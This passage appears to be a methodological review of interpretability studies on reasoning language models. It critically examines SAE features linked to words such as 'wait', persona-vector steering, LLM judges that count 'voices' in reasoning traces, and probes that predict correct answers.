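The lists also don't show which features account for the 316 and 391 in the coverage results. The paper does not define the activation ratio, but it is probably the share of tokens on which a feature is active. If it were the share of traces, and the list showed the largest increases, the personality category could have gained at most about 115 features per trace, well below either figure. A feature that is active on 6% of tokens will usually appear at least once even in a short trace, so making it more frequent would change the entropy but not the coverage. The features that raised coverage must mostly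 be rarer.

### Other explanations for the increase

Kim and colleagues report results for personality and expertise features but not for the 11,877 or more features labelled "other", which would make a useful control. If coverage among these rose by a similar proportion (2.5% to 5.8%), each trace would activate roughly 300 to 690 more of them. Steering would then have broadened the model's activity in general, and there would be no reason to single out personality or expertise. A much smaller rise would support the paper's interpretation, although the labels would still need checking.

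Trace length could account for some of the increase as well. Longer texts give rare features more chances to appear, and the statistical adjustment assumes that coverage rises by the same amount each time length doubles. This may be wrong. Suppose that a category has 1,000 features, each active on one token in 1,000 at random. The expected coverage is:

1,000 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

where n is the number of tokens. Going from 200 tokens to 400 adds about 149 features, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds about 233. If the model fitted to the data assumes a constant increase, it could attribute some of the difference to steering.

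Real features vary in how common they are, so the actual curve will have a different shape. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) measured the share of features that were active at least once in samples of different sizes. With enough prompts, this share passed 99% in several dictionaries for a model's first layer, but it was lower in dictionaries for deeper layers. Researchers could avoid assuming a curve by cutting the steered traces to the length of the unsteered ones and counting again.

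More varied wording might produce the same result even at equal length. Coverage and entropy closely resemble two standard measures of vocabulary. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) describes abundance, the number of different words in a text, and evenness, how equally often the text uses them. Many features respond to particular words. A trace that moves from "Subtracting 46 from 77 gives me 31" to "Hmm, that's way higher than 75" uses new kinds of words and so will activate new features, which could happen without any change in the model's approach to the problem.

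One could test this by having another model rewrite the unsteered traces in livelier and more varied language while keeping the same calculations in the same order. If the rewritten traces activated as many extra features as the steered ones, wording alone could explain the result.

The steering vector itself might also activate some of the features. Kim and colleagues added it to the residual stream at layer 15, which is also where they measured the features. Write d for the direction of feature 30939. At a strength of 10, the encoder's input to feature i becomes:

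wᵢ · (h + 10d) + bᵢ = (wᵢ · h + bᵢ) + 10(wᵢ · d)

If the input was −0.5 before steering and wᵢ · d is 0.06, the new input is 0.1. With the ReLU encoder described earlier, the feature would switch on even if the text were the same. This dictionary uses a variant in which the input must also exceed a learned threshold, but the vector could push the input past that too. Because the researchers added the vector at every token, adjusting for length would not remove the effect.

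The paper doesn't specify whether the vector was still in place when the researchers recorded the features. They could rule out this explanation by running the finished traces through the model with steering turned off. They did something similar in another analysis, running traces from several models through an unsteered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DeepSeek-R1's traces activated a wider and more even range of personality and expertise features than those of three ordinary chat models. No steering vector could have caused that difference, but the analysis compares different models' writing, so it doesn't show what steering changes.

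### Voices that a judge finds in the text

Kim and colleagues also found evidence for diversity in the text of the traces. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to estimate how many perspectives, or voices, each trace contained. For each voice, the model filled in the BFI-10, a Big Five questionnaire with two items per trait, and wrote a short description of the voice's expertise. It then assigned each part of the trace to a voice.

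In a chemistry problem, for example, it found five voices in DeepSeek-R1's trace. Their agreeableness scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 4, 4, 3, 1 and 3. The 1 went to a "critical verifier" that questioned earlier assumptions. The researchers measured personality diversity as the standard deviation of these scores, so a trace with only one voice scores zero. Here it was 1.10 for agreeableness and 1.47 for neuroticism.

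They compared the two reasoning models with their related chat models, adjusting for the number of voices. These are the differences in diversity for each trait:

| Trait | DeepSeek-R1 vs DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B vs Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.110 | +0.268 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.291 | −0.402 |
| Extraversion | +0.103 | +0.253 |
| Agreeableness | +0.297 | +0.490 |
| Neuroticism | +0.567 | +0.825 |

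Variation in conscientiousness fell, so the judge did not simply give reasoning models more varied scores on every trait. Kim and colleagues note that this matches research on human teams, in which varied extraversion and neuroticism help performance but varied conscientiousness harms it. The fall may instead come from the questionnaire. Its two items for conscientiousness are about being lazy and doing a thorough job, and nearly every part of a careful solution will seem thorough.

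The other traits have similar problems. One of the two agreeableness items is whether someone "tends to find fault with others". A passage that corrects an earlier step will score low on agreeableness even if the model is only checking its arithmetic. A passage that expresses uncertainty may seem nervous. The judge could be mistaking stages of problem solving for personality traits.

The judge's instructions list "wait", "but" and "actually" among the possible signs of a new voice, along with shifts from calculation to verification. The judge must also treat each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives. A model that often writes "wait" will therefore tend to be counted as having more voices, almost by definition. Adjusting for the number of voices helps with the diversity scores, but it doesn't show that the voices are real.

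The researchers measured diversity of expertise by converting the judge's descriptions into vectors with a separate model and calculating how far the vectors lay from their average. Both reasoning models scored higher than their related chat models. In the chemistry example, however, the five kinds of expertise include planning, recalling similar reactions, visualising molecules and checking for mistakes, all of which a single chemist would do.

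A trace from one of the paper's training experiments shows that the assigned personalities fit the voices only loosely. As Qwen-2.5-3B learned to solve Countdown puzzles, the judge went from finding one voice to finding two. The paper's main text describes the trial-and-error voice as high in extraversion, but a figure caption describes it as less extraverted than the earlier single voice. Kim and colleagues also take the later trace's use of "we" as a sign that the voices recognise themselves as a group, although mathematicians routinely write "we" when working alone.

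### Checking the judge on human debates

The researchers tested the judge on 1,196 conversations from the Intelligence Squared Debates Corpus, which contains debates among two to eight people. They removed the speakers' names and joined each debate into one block of text. The judge's estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers, and its estimates of the number of turns had a correlation of 0.89.

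It was also fairly good at identifying speakers, assigning 82% of tokens to the right person in debates with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. The diversity of expertise it inferred had a moderate correlation (0.55) with the diversity in the speakers' biographies, which is respectable given that people don't always reveal their profession in a debate.

These tests show that the judge can separate the speakers in a text. They don't cover the Big Five scores, because the debaters' personalities were unknown. A fair test of those scores would need transcripts of people who had completed the questionnaire themselves.

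Every debate also had at least two speakers, so the judge was never tested on a text with only one. Single-speaker texts are the more important test for reasoning traces, where the question is whether there are separate voices at all. Researchers could give the judge transcripts of individual people solving Countdown puzzles aloud, including their false starts and corrections. If it regularly found three or four voices in those, its counts for DeepSeek-R1 would be weak evidence of whether the model simulates a group.

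## Do reasoning features track reasoning or its wording?

A judge that treats "wait" as a sign of a new voice may only be counting words, and the labels on SAE features have a similar weakness. A feature that is active when a model corrects a mistake might represent the correction, or just the words that usually come with it. Several groups have improved models' answers by steering such features, which is the best evidence that some of them represent reasoning. But Ma and colleagues tested hundreds of candidate features and found none that reliably tracked reasoning. These results conflict less than they seem to, because steering a feature that responds only to wording can still change what a model does next.

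### Features that are active near reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, searched for reasoning features in layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the model that Kim and colleagues steered at layer 15. They compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that the traces used far more often. Words of this kind express uncertainty ("perhaps"), reflection ("however") or exploration ("alternatively"). They then gave each SAE feature a ReasonScore:

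score = p · H^0.7 − q

Here p is the feature's share of all feature activity within a few tokens of the ten words, and q is its share everywhere else. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 (only one) to 1 (all equally). A feature that responds only to "wait" has H = 0 and cannot score well, but a feature that responds to hedging words in general can.

The researchers read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to fit uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered with each of these on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, at twice the feature's highest recorded activation. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point. They tested these nine, and a tenth that shortened the traces, on two more benchmarks: AIME 2024, which has 30 harder maths problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice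 science questions. The model answered each question four times, and the most common answer counted. These are some of the results:

| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | Tokens per trace on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 50.0% | 93.2% | 3,900 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 52.0% | 95.4% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 51.0% | 94.0% | 4,700 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 53.0% | 95.0% | 3,600 |
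| 3942 | 56.7% | 46.5% | 93.0% | 3,400 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 2.2% with traces 20.5% longer, but these figures come from different features. Feature 4395 produced the 2.2-point gain, with traces only about 5% longer. Feature 16778 produced the 20.5% increase in length, and its gain was 0.8 points, or four problems. The largest gain on AIME came from feature 61104, which made traces slightly shorter on all three tests. Longer reasoning therefore can't fully explain the gains.

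The gains are small, however. The 2.2 points on MATH-500 amount to 11 problems, and the researchers chose the features because they did well on that test. AIME and GPQA are fairer tests because the researchers didn't use them to choose the features. The published table covers seven of the ten features, and six of those raised scores on both AIME and GPQA. The three missing features may have done worse.

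Galichin and colleagues also tested where the features come from. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned the SAE on reasoning traces, on the reasoning model's activations, or on both. They counted a feature as present if some direction in the SAE's dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. None of the 46 features was present in the base model on general text, and only 4% were present on reasoning traces. With both the reasoning model and the traces, 51% to 60% were present, depending on the order of training.

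This counts against the simplest wording explanation. If the features only detected words, more of them should have appeared in the base model, which read the same words. But the method missed at least 40% of the features even where all of them should have been present, and training may have rotated a direction for "wait" without changing its role.

### Redirecting a failing trace

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, choose features by what they do to the output instead of when they are active. Their method, SAE-Steering, targets five strategies, including backtracking, planning and checking an answer by a different route. It has two stages:

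1. Multiply each feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into word scores. Keep the feature if at least two of the ten words it promotes most are keywords for the strategy. This cuts 65,536 features to a few hundred at most.
2. Steer with each remaining feature for 512 tokens on 50 maths responses. Keep the one that most often makes GPT-4o, as judge, say that the strategy is more evident than without steering.

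On new AIME problems, steering with the chosen features made the intended strategy more evident 76% of the time, compared with 62% for difference-in-means vectors and 41% for raising the probability of the keywords. In one example, raising the probability of "another" made the model write "let me check m=another value" and keep testing numbers, whereas steering with the feature made it look for another approach.

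To see whether this helps with accuracy, Fang and colleagues collected responses that had ended in a wrong answer. They added "wait" to the end of the reasoning so that the model would continue, and steered the continuation with a strategy chosen by a separate trained classifier. The table shows how many wrong answers the model corrected:

| Model | Test | "Wait" alone | "Wait" and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
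| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 21% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | AIME 2025 | 1% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | GPQA | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 5% | 12% |

The average improvement of seven points given in the abstract applies only to questions the model had already got wrong. If a model gets 10% of a test wrong, correcting another 7% of those errors raises its overall score by 0.7 points. In ordinary use nobody knows which answers are wrong, and steering might also make some correct answers wrong.

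The comparison with keywords suggests that the features do more than promote a few words. But the SAEs in the main experiments come from the models' last layer. If the researchers added the vector to that layer's output, as is usual, no later layer processes it, so it can only change which token comes next. The model would then change strategy only because it continues from its own new words. The feature probably works better than the keyword method because it shifts the scores of the whole vocabulary together, making "approach" more likely as well as "another". In Qwen3-8B, features from layers after the 20th also worked well, so the same effect may be possible at earlier layers, whose output the model processes further.

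### Drawing reasoning out of base models

If the directions carry reasoning, they might help a model that has had no reasoning training. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) by combining two models. A base model writes the text while a reasoning model processes it. A small SAE on the reasoning model's activations identifies which kind of step should come next, such as checking a result, and the researchers add a vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations.

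The SAE has only about 15 features, learned from the average activations of whole sentences, so each feature covers a broad type of step. For each type, the researchers searched for the vector that made the base model most likely to write the reasoning model's sentence. They also trained one general vector on randomly chosen traces to capture the overall style.

The best result came from Qwen2.5-32B guided by QwQ-32B. On MATH-500, the base model scored 63.4%, the hybrid 84.4% and QwQ-32B 86.4%. The hybrid therefore closed 91% of the gap while steering about 12% of tokens. Results for other pairs varied widely. On the same test, steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's score only from 27.8% to 29.6%, although its reasoning counterpart scored 79.8%.

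Venhoff and colleagues also removed parts of the best hybrid to see what mattered:

| Version | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% |
| General style vector only | 76.8% |
| Style vector and random directions | 77.2% |
| Style vector and the learned vectors for randomly chosen steps | 77.8% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |

The style vector alone accounted for 13.4 of the 21 points. It mainly made the explanations more self-contained and more like a teacher's, so most of the gain didn't depend on choosing a particular reasoning step. The other 7.6 points required applying the right vector at the right time, which is decent evidence that the vectors for different steps are not interchangeable.

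Some of those points may come from the reasoning model. At each steered token, the hybrid tries several strengths and keeps the word to which the reasoning model assigns the highest probability. Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors hold too little information to supply answers to hundreds of problems, but the reasoning model's choices add information each time. The random directions did little better than style alone, which suggests that these choices were not enough by themselves. However, the random vectors may have been too short to produce many different words to choose from.

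An even simpler intervention has a larger effect. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) steered one feature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the first generated token only. With a prompt that asked for a direct answer, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% that the model reached when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The model could already do the sums, and the feature seems to make it show its working, since replies grew from 17 tokens on average to 83.

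To test whether wording explained the feature's activity, He and colleagues used a prompt that asked for the words "First", "Next" and "Therefore" but no calculation. The feature was less active under this prompt than under the direct one. It evidently responds to more than those words, though it may still respond to how a prompt asks for an answer.

Suppressing 25 such features in Qwen3-4B while the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning cut accuracy on GSM8K from 61.1% to 12.1%, but the replies became slightly longer. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) similarly found that blocking a main reasoning feature produced more phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me think" without any progress on the problem. A model can therefore keep the wording of reasoning while losing the substance. Suppressing 25 unrelated features just as strongly would show how much of the lost accuracy is due to general damage.

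### Why a sparsity penalty favours "wait"

Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect SAEs to pick up wording. Backtracking varies widely in form and subject, but the word "wait" is much the same each time. A single feature for "wait" adds little to the sparsity penalty and is useful in many traces. Describing everything else about a particular piece of backtracking would take many features, each contributing little to the reconstruction.

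They make this precise with a simple model of an activation:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ stands for the cue word and a for its strength. The random vector g stands for everything that varies between traces, spread evenly over many other directions, and b is its overall size. To make it easy for the SAE, Ma and colleagues give it a dictionary that already contains all the right directions. It only has to choose how strongly to use each one. If the activation extends a distance x along a direction, the SAE picks the value z that minimises:

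(x − z)² + λ|z|

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The solution is x − λ/2, or zero if x is smaller than λ/2.

Suppose that a = 1, b = 1 and λ = 0.6, and that g is spread over 100 directions. The cue and the varied content then have about the same total length. The SAE shrinks the cue from 1 to 0.7. But the varied content extends only about 0.1 along each of its directions, well below the cut-off of 0.3, so the SAE sets nearly all of it to zero and keeps, on average, about 0.04% of the content's squared length. The more directions the content is spread over, the less the SAE keeps. A similar result holds for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features instead of applying a penalty.

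The argument shows how a feature for "wait" could separate reasoning from other text without representing the reasoning, but it rests on the assumption that the traces have only the cue in common. If the model had one direction for "my last step was wrong", whatever the subject or wording, that direction would be just as stable as "wait" and the SAE would keep it too. The algebra can't show whether such directions exist, which is the question at issue. Ma and colleagues present the argument as motivation for their experiments.

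### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

The researchers first looked for reasoning features in the usual way. For each SAE, they compared activations on reasoning traces with activations on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and took the 100 features with the biggest difference. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

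They then found the words that activated each feature most and inserted a few into ordinary passages. A typical test added three words to a 64-token passage. They tried eight methods, including putting the words at the front, scattering them and inserting short phrases. They classified each feature by the largest effect among the eight.

The full study covers 22 combinations of model, layer, reasoning dataset and method of ranking features. In the 14 main combinations, 45% to 90% of the candidate features became more active when the words were present. Across all 22, the range was 43% to 96%. For DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the figure was 77% with traces from maths problems and 59% with traces from more general questions.

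These percentages include small effects. If only large effects count, the range is 23% to 66% in the main configurations and 1% to 2% in the small model Gemma 2 2B. Taking the best of eight methods does not explain the results, because chance alone would rarely produce a d of 0.2 with 500 passages in each group. But a small rise in activation does not mean that a feature responds to the passage as it would to reasoning.

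For one configuration, Ma and colleagues also reported the activation values. Across features, the mean rose from 417 to 550 after the insertions, almost matching the 558 for real reasoning. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning. A few very active features probably account for the close match in the means, and the typical feature was still less active on text with the insertions than on real reasoning.

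The test most weakens claims based only on activation. If a feature activates strongly on a stray "wait" in a news story, researchers cannot use it by itself to count how often a model backtracks. But many candidate features passed the test and needed a harder one.

### Searching for counterexamples

For the features that inserted words did not activate, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro as an adversary. It looked at each feature's most activating passages, guessed what the feature detected, and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

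- **False positives:** passages without reasoning that raise the feature above half its highest activation on the original traces.
- **False negatives:** paraphrases of reasoning passages that keep the meaning but leave the feature below 5% of that highest activation.

Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each, and usually needed only one or two. It then judged whether each feature was a genuine reasoning feature. In the main configurations, it rejected all 248 features, 236 of them with high confidence.

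One feature in Gemma 3 4B seemed to detect planning, but it was also active on a passage telling tourists how to reach a ruined temple, which used the same pattern of "to do this, first you need to". Another feature was active when the model wrote that it needed to work out how many stickers Jane had left after giving some away, but it was barely active when a paraphrase described the same subtraction impersonally.

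These are good reasons to reject labels like "mathematical reasoning", but the standard is very strict. Directions to a temple are a plan, even if nobody is solving a maths problem, so a feature for planning ought to respond to them. Some of the paraphrases also removed the reasoning process as well as its wording. One turned a model's account of choosing its next step into a statement about the uses of machine learning in healthcare, where a feature for deciding what to do next should be inactive.

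The test would be easier to interpret if the researchers also ran it on features whose meaning is well established, such as one for French text. If Gemini rejected most of those too, its 248 rejections would be better evidence about the test than about reasoning.

Ma and colleagues tested single features chosen by differences in activation, and they do not claim that SAEs contain nothing about reasoning. A feature could respond to both a cue and the reasoning that goes with it, or the model could spread the relevant information over many features.

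### Looking at passages instead of tokens

A later study, *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some of that information can be found. Most SAEs analyse one token at a time, which makes individual words especially important. The researchers instead averaged a model's activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an SAE to reconstruct the averages. They compared it with two token-level SAEs for the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with the same dictionary size and training text.

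Researchers looked for features that detect backtracking, then removed verbal cues such as "wait" from new passages while keeping the change of plan. The best passage-level feature still detected backtracking in 66% of these passages, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected it in under 5%. The passage-level SAE was just as sparse, so sparsity alone does not prevent an SAE from capturing backtracking. Averaging across a passage probably helps because details of individual words partly cancel out, while whatever is present throughout the passage remains.

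As with the emotion probes, though, a feature can detect a change of plan without helping to produce one. The study's steering tests measured whether features moved text towards a concept, not whether the backtracking feature helped a model solve problems.

### A small steering test

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top-ranked features for maths traces:

| Feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
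|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is severe, though the abstract describes the changes as "minimal". The lower score is well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. The researchers tried only one strength, twice the feature's highest activation, and a lower one might have had a different effect. Three features in one model are also too few to show that reasoning features in general don't help.

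How Ma and colleagues chose their features may also matter. Fang and colleagues compared ReasonScore, which selects features by their activation, with their own method, which selects features by the words they promote. They could control a reasoning strategy with 27% to 33% of the features ReasonScore selected, compared with 52% to 61% of those their own method selected. Ma and colleagues also selected features by activation, so these three may simply have been poor for steering.

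### When a wording feature is still a useful lever

A feature could fail all of Ma and colleagues' tests and still improve a model's answers. A correction usually follows "wait", so a vector that only makes the word more likely could lead the model to look for a mistake and find one. The feature would then help cause the correction without representing it. Ma and colleagues accept this, but they object to inferring from better scores that the feature itself encodes reasoning.

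In Fang and colleagues' experiment, adding "wait" alone and letting the model continue corrected about a fifth of its wrong answers on MATH-500, which fits this account. Some of those corrections may come from the extra chance to answer. A cue can prompt a model to check its work, but the model still has to be able to find the mistake. On AIME, where problems are harder, adding the word corrected only 1% to 7% of wrong answers.

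The model's state before a cue such as "wait" also affects the reasoning that follows. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) identified features in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B that make "wait" more or less likely. Depending on which feature was steered, the model started again, recalled something it knew, expressed doubt or checked its answer. A single word can therefore introduce several kinds of reasoning, and features that seem only to trigger the word may help select which kind follows.

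None of these studies tested feature 30939, the surprise feature that doubled accuracy on Countdown. Ma and colleagues studied the same model, but only at layer 19 and with Galichin and colleagues' dictionary, while feature 30939 comes from a different dictionary for layer 15. Showing that it responds to wording would add little, because Kim and colleagues already describe it as a discourse marker. The more important question is how a marker for surprise leads to more correct answers.

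One could test this by steering with the feature while preventing the model from writing "oh", "wait" and similar words. If accuracy stayed near 55%, the gain would not depend on those words; if it fell back towards 27%, they would be essential to it. The reverse experiment would insert the same words into unsteered traces, at about the places where the steered model writes them, to measure how much of the gain they produce without the vector.

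## Do persona directions predict or improve correct answers?

Kim and colleagues steered with one direction from the first token of a trace to the last. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tracked eight directions at once, for different parts of problem solving, and steered with different ones at different points. They call the changing mixture of these directions a "polylogue", without meaning that the model contains separate voices. They tested whether the directions match the text, predict correct answers and can be used to improve accuracy. In the three reasoning models, the directions predicted correctness fairly well, but random directions did nearly as well.

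### Eight problem-solving personas

The personas come from Alan Schoenfeld's research on how people solve maths problems, which divides the work into episodes such as reading, planning and verifying. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, used eight such episodes to label the sentences in models' traces. Herrmann and colleagues turned each label into a persona:

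| Persona | Role |
|---|---|
| Interpreter | Restates the problem |
| Analyst | Identifies structure and constraints |
| Planner | Outlines an approach |
| Solver | Carries out the calculations |
| Explorer | Tries alternative ideas |
| Verifier | Checks results |
| Monitor | Tracks progress and notices confusion |
| Arbiter | Commits to a final answer |

They made the vectors with Anthropic's persona-vector pipeline, using opposing prompts such as "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". For reasoning models, they averaged activations only over the text after the reasoning trace, but used the vectors to study the trace. A direction for presenting a plan to a user may not match how the model searches for one while reasoning.

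At each token t, the score for persona k is the projection of the activation aₜ onto that persona's vector vₖ:

sₖ,ₜ = (vₖ · aₜ) / ‖vₖ‖

Dividing by the vector's length, ‖vₖ‖, stops a persona from scoring higher just because its vector is longer. The eight scores at every token make up the polylogue.

The scores are far from independent. The solver and verifier vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.75, ignoring its sign, so a shift of 1 along one also changes the score for the other by about 0.75. To measure the overlap across all eight, the researchers calculated an effective rank:

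r = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the i-th of a set of perpendicular directions. If eight directions had equal shares, r would be 8. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, the smallest of the four models tested, had an r of 1.85, the same as shares of 70%, 20% and 10% would give. The highest value was 3.74, so the eight personas amount to roughly two to four independent measurements.

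### Agreement with the visible text

The first test used traces for 2,660 MMLU-Pro questions, 190 from each of 14 subjects. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labelled each paragraph of the traces with one persona. For each paragraph, Herrmann and colleagues then ranked the personas by average projection, after adjusting for overlap and differences in scale. A paragraph's score is 1 divided by the rank of its labelled persona, so it scores 1 if that persona ranks first and 1/2 if it ranks second.

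A random order would score 0.34 on average. A harder comparison is a fixed order that always puts the most common label first:

| Model | Projections | Most common first |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 |

The projections beat the fixed order in only two of the four models, and in one of those by just 0.01. The fixed order is hard to beat because a few labels cover most paragraphs. A single label per paragraph may also be too crude, since a paragraph can include both exploring an idea and checking it.

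For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the only model of the four without reasoning training, the projections were barely better than a random order. Its explorer direction stayed active through the middle of its replies, although the labels show almost no exploration there. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the model may be exploring without writing it down, or that the vector may not be specific to exploring. The second explanation seems more likely because this model's projections hardly match its text.

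### Predicting correct answers

The second test was whether the scores could predict if an answer was correct. The researchers divided each trace's paragraphs into 20 equal stretches and averaged each persona's score over each stretch. They added each persona's variability, its score at the final token and a few measures of which persona was highest, which gave 186 numbers per trace. They then trained a logistic regression to predict correctness from these numbers, with a penalty that set most of the coefficients to zero.

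They repeated the procedure with eight random vectors in place of the persona vectors. A third predictor used the whole activation at the last token, compressed to 128 numbers. The table gives each predictor's AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Random vectors | Persona vectors | Last activation |
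|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Persona directions for planning, exploring and verifying predicted whether Phi-4-reasoning gets the right answer with an AUC of 0.87, but random vectors reached 0.84. The result is therefore not strong evidence that these behaviours determine whether the model answers correctly. Most of the predictive information must be available from the activations in general, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that they can't attribute it to the meaning of the personas.

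A toy example shows how a meaningless direction can predict correctness. Suppose activations average (6, 4) in correct traces and (2, 2) in wrong ones. Projecting them onto a "verifier" direction of (0.6, 0.8) gives averages of 6.8 and 2.8, which separates the two groups. An arbitrary direction, (0.8, −0.6), also separates them, with averages of 2.4 and 0.4. Only a direction perpendicular to the difference between the groups' averages would give both the same value. In a real model, one random direction would capture much less of this difference, but the regression can combine eight such directions across 20 stretches of text.

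The activations could differ for many reasons, including question difficulty. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which a linear probe could predict whether a model would answer a trivia question correctly before it started writing, though this was harder for maths.

The persona vectors did slightly better than the random ones in all three reasoning models. This might be a real advantage, but the researchers drew only one set of eight random vectors, and another set could have done better or worse. Drawing a few hundred sets and counting how many did as well as the persona vectors would show whether the advantage is real.

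Herrmann and colleagues argue that the advantage of personas is that people can interpret the coefficients. In the DeepSeek model, the largest by far was −0.74, for the monitor's score at the final token. They take this to mean that an answer is more likely to be wrong if the model is still monitoring its own reasoning at the end. But a regression on random vectors would also produce large coefficients, which nobody would interpret psychologically. The label "monitor" therefore needs separate evidence, and the comparison with the text provides little.

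### Traces that may have stopped too early

A simpler reason for the monitor result may be that the experiment limited each sequence to 3,072 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Li and colleagues found that Phi-4-reasoning averaged 9,957 tokens on olympiad maths problems. MMLU-Pro questions are easier and should need fewer, but many traces could still have hit the limit.

A trace that hits the limit stops mid-reasoning and usually contains no answer. Its final activation would probably score higher for monitoring or analysis than for committing to an answer. The regression could then predict wrong answers well just by detecting unfinished traces. Random vectors could do the same, because activations mid-calculation differ in many ways from those at the end of a finished reply.

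This would explain why prediction worked much better for the reasoning models than for Qwen, which writes shorter replies, and why scores at the final token were among the strongest predictors in all three reasoning models but not in Qwen. It is also consistent with the accuracy figures. Qwen answered 62.1% of these questions correctly, more than the DeepSeek model (60.3%) or Phi-4-reasoning (56.0%), although all three are the same size and the other two have had reasoning training. Repeating the regression on finished traces alone would show how well the scores still predict correct answers.

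Text alone might also predict correctness. Li and colleagues fitted a similar regression to 500 traces, using only sentence labels and token counts. Longer traces and those with a larger share of exploration were more often wrong. Traces in which exploration led to monitoring were more often right, so monitoring does not by itself suggest a wrong answer. Herrmann and colleagues did not compare their predictor with one based on length or labels.

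### Steering one paragraph at a time

For the third test, the researchers took the five largest coefficients for a particular persona in a particular stretch of the trace. They added the persona's vector in that stretch if the coefficient was positive and subtracted it if the coefficient was negative. In the DeepSeek model, for example, this meant steering towards the interpreter at the start and towards the planner and arbiter near the end. They could not use the strongest predictor, the monitor's score at the final token, because that score doesn't belong to a stretch.

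They chose these targets using the 2,660 questions from the earlier tests and measured accuracy on 504 different ones. This avoids the main problem with Potertì and colleagues' role vectors, which were chosen and scored on the same questions. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| Model | No steering | Steered | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.3% | 64.1% | +4 |
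| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3% | 64.5% | +11 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.4% | 48.8% | +22 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% | −73 |

With steering, Phi-4-reasoning lost about twice as many correct answers as the other three models gained together. The loss is far too large to be chance. The largest gain, 4.4 points, is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, and the other two gains are smaller. Herrmann and colleagues report no significance tests and advise caution about the smaller gains.

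Phi-4-reasoning also had the highest AUC, so good prediction did not lead to good steering. A direction can be active when a model is about to fail without causing the failure. The settings may also have been wrong. The researchers chose each model's layer and steering strength in an earlier phase with four personas, and only one of those, the solver, is among the final eight.

The method may also steer at the wrong time, because it uses the typical number of paragraphs in a trace to convert stretches of the trace into paragraph numbers. If a typical trace has 40 paragraphs, "near the end" might mean paragraphs 37 and 38. In a trace that needs 80, the model would be pushed towards its final answer before it was halfway through. This push can be strong. In one of the paper's examples, the DeepSeek model committed to a solution and stopped reasoning after being steered towards the arbiter in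 the fourth paragraph.

The same effect could raise accuracy when there is a token limit, because a model that would have run out of tokens might now give an answer, and some of those answers would be right. Counting unanswered questions, as with the role-play features, would show whether this happened.

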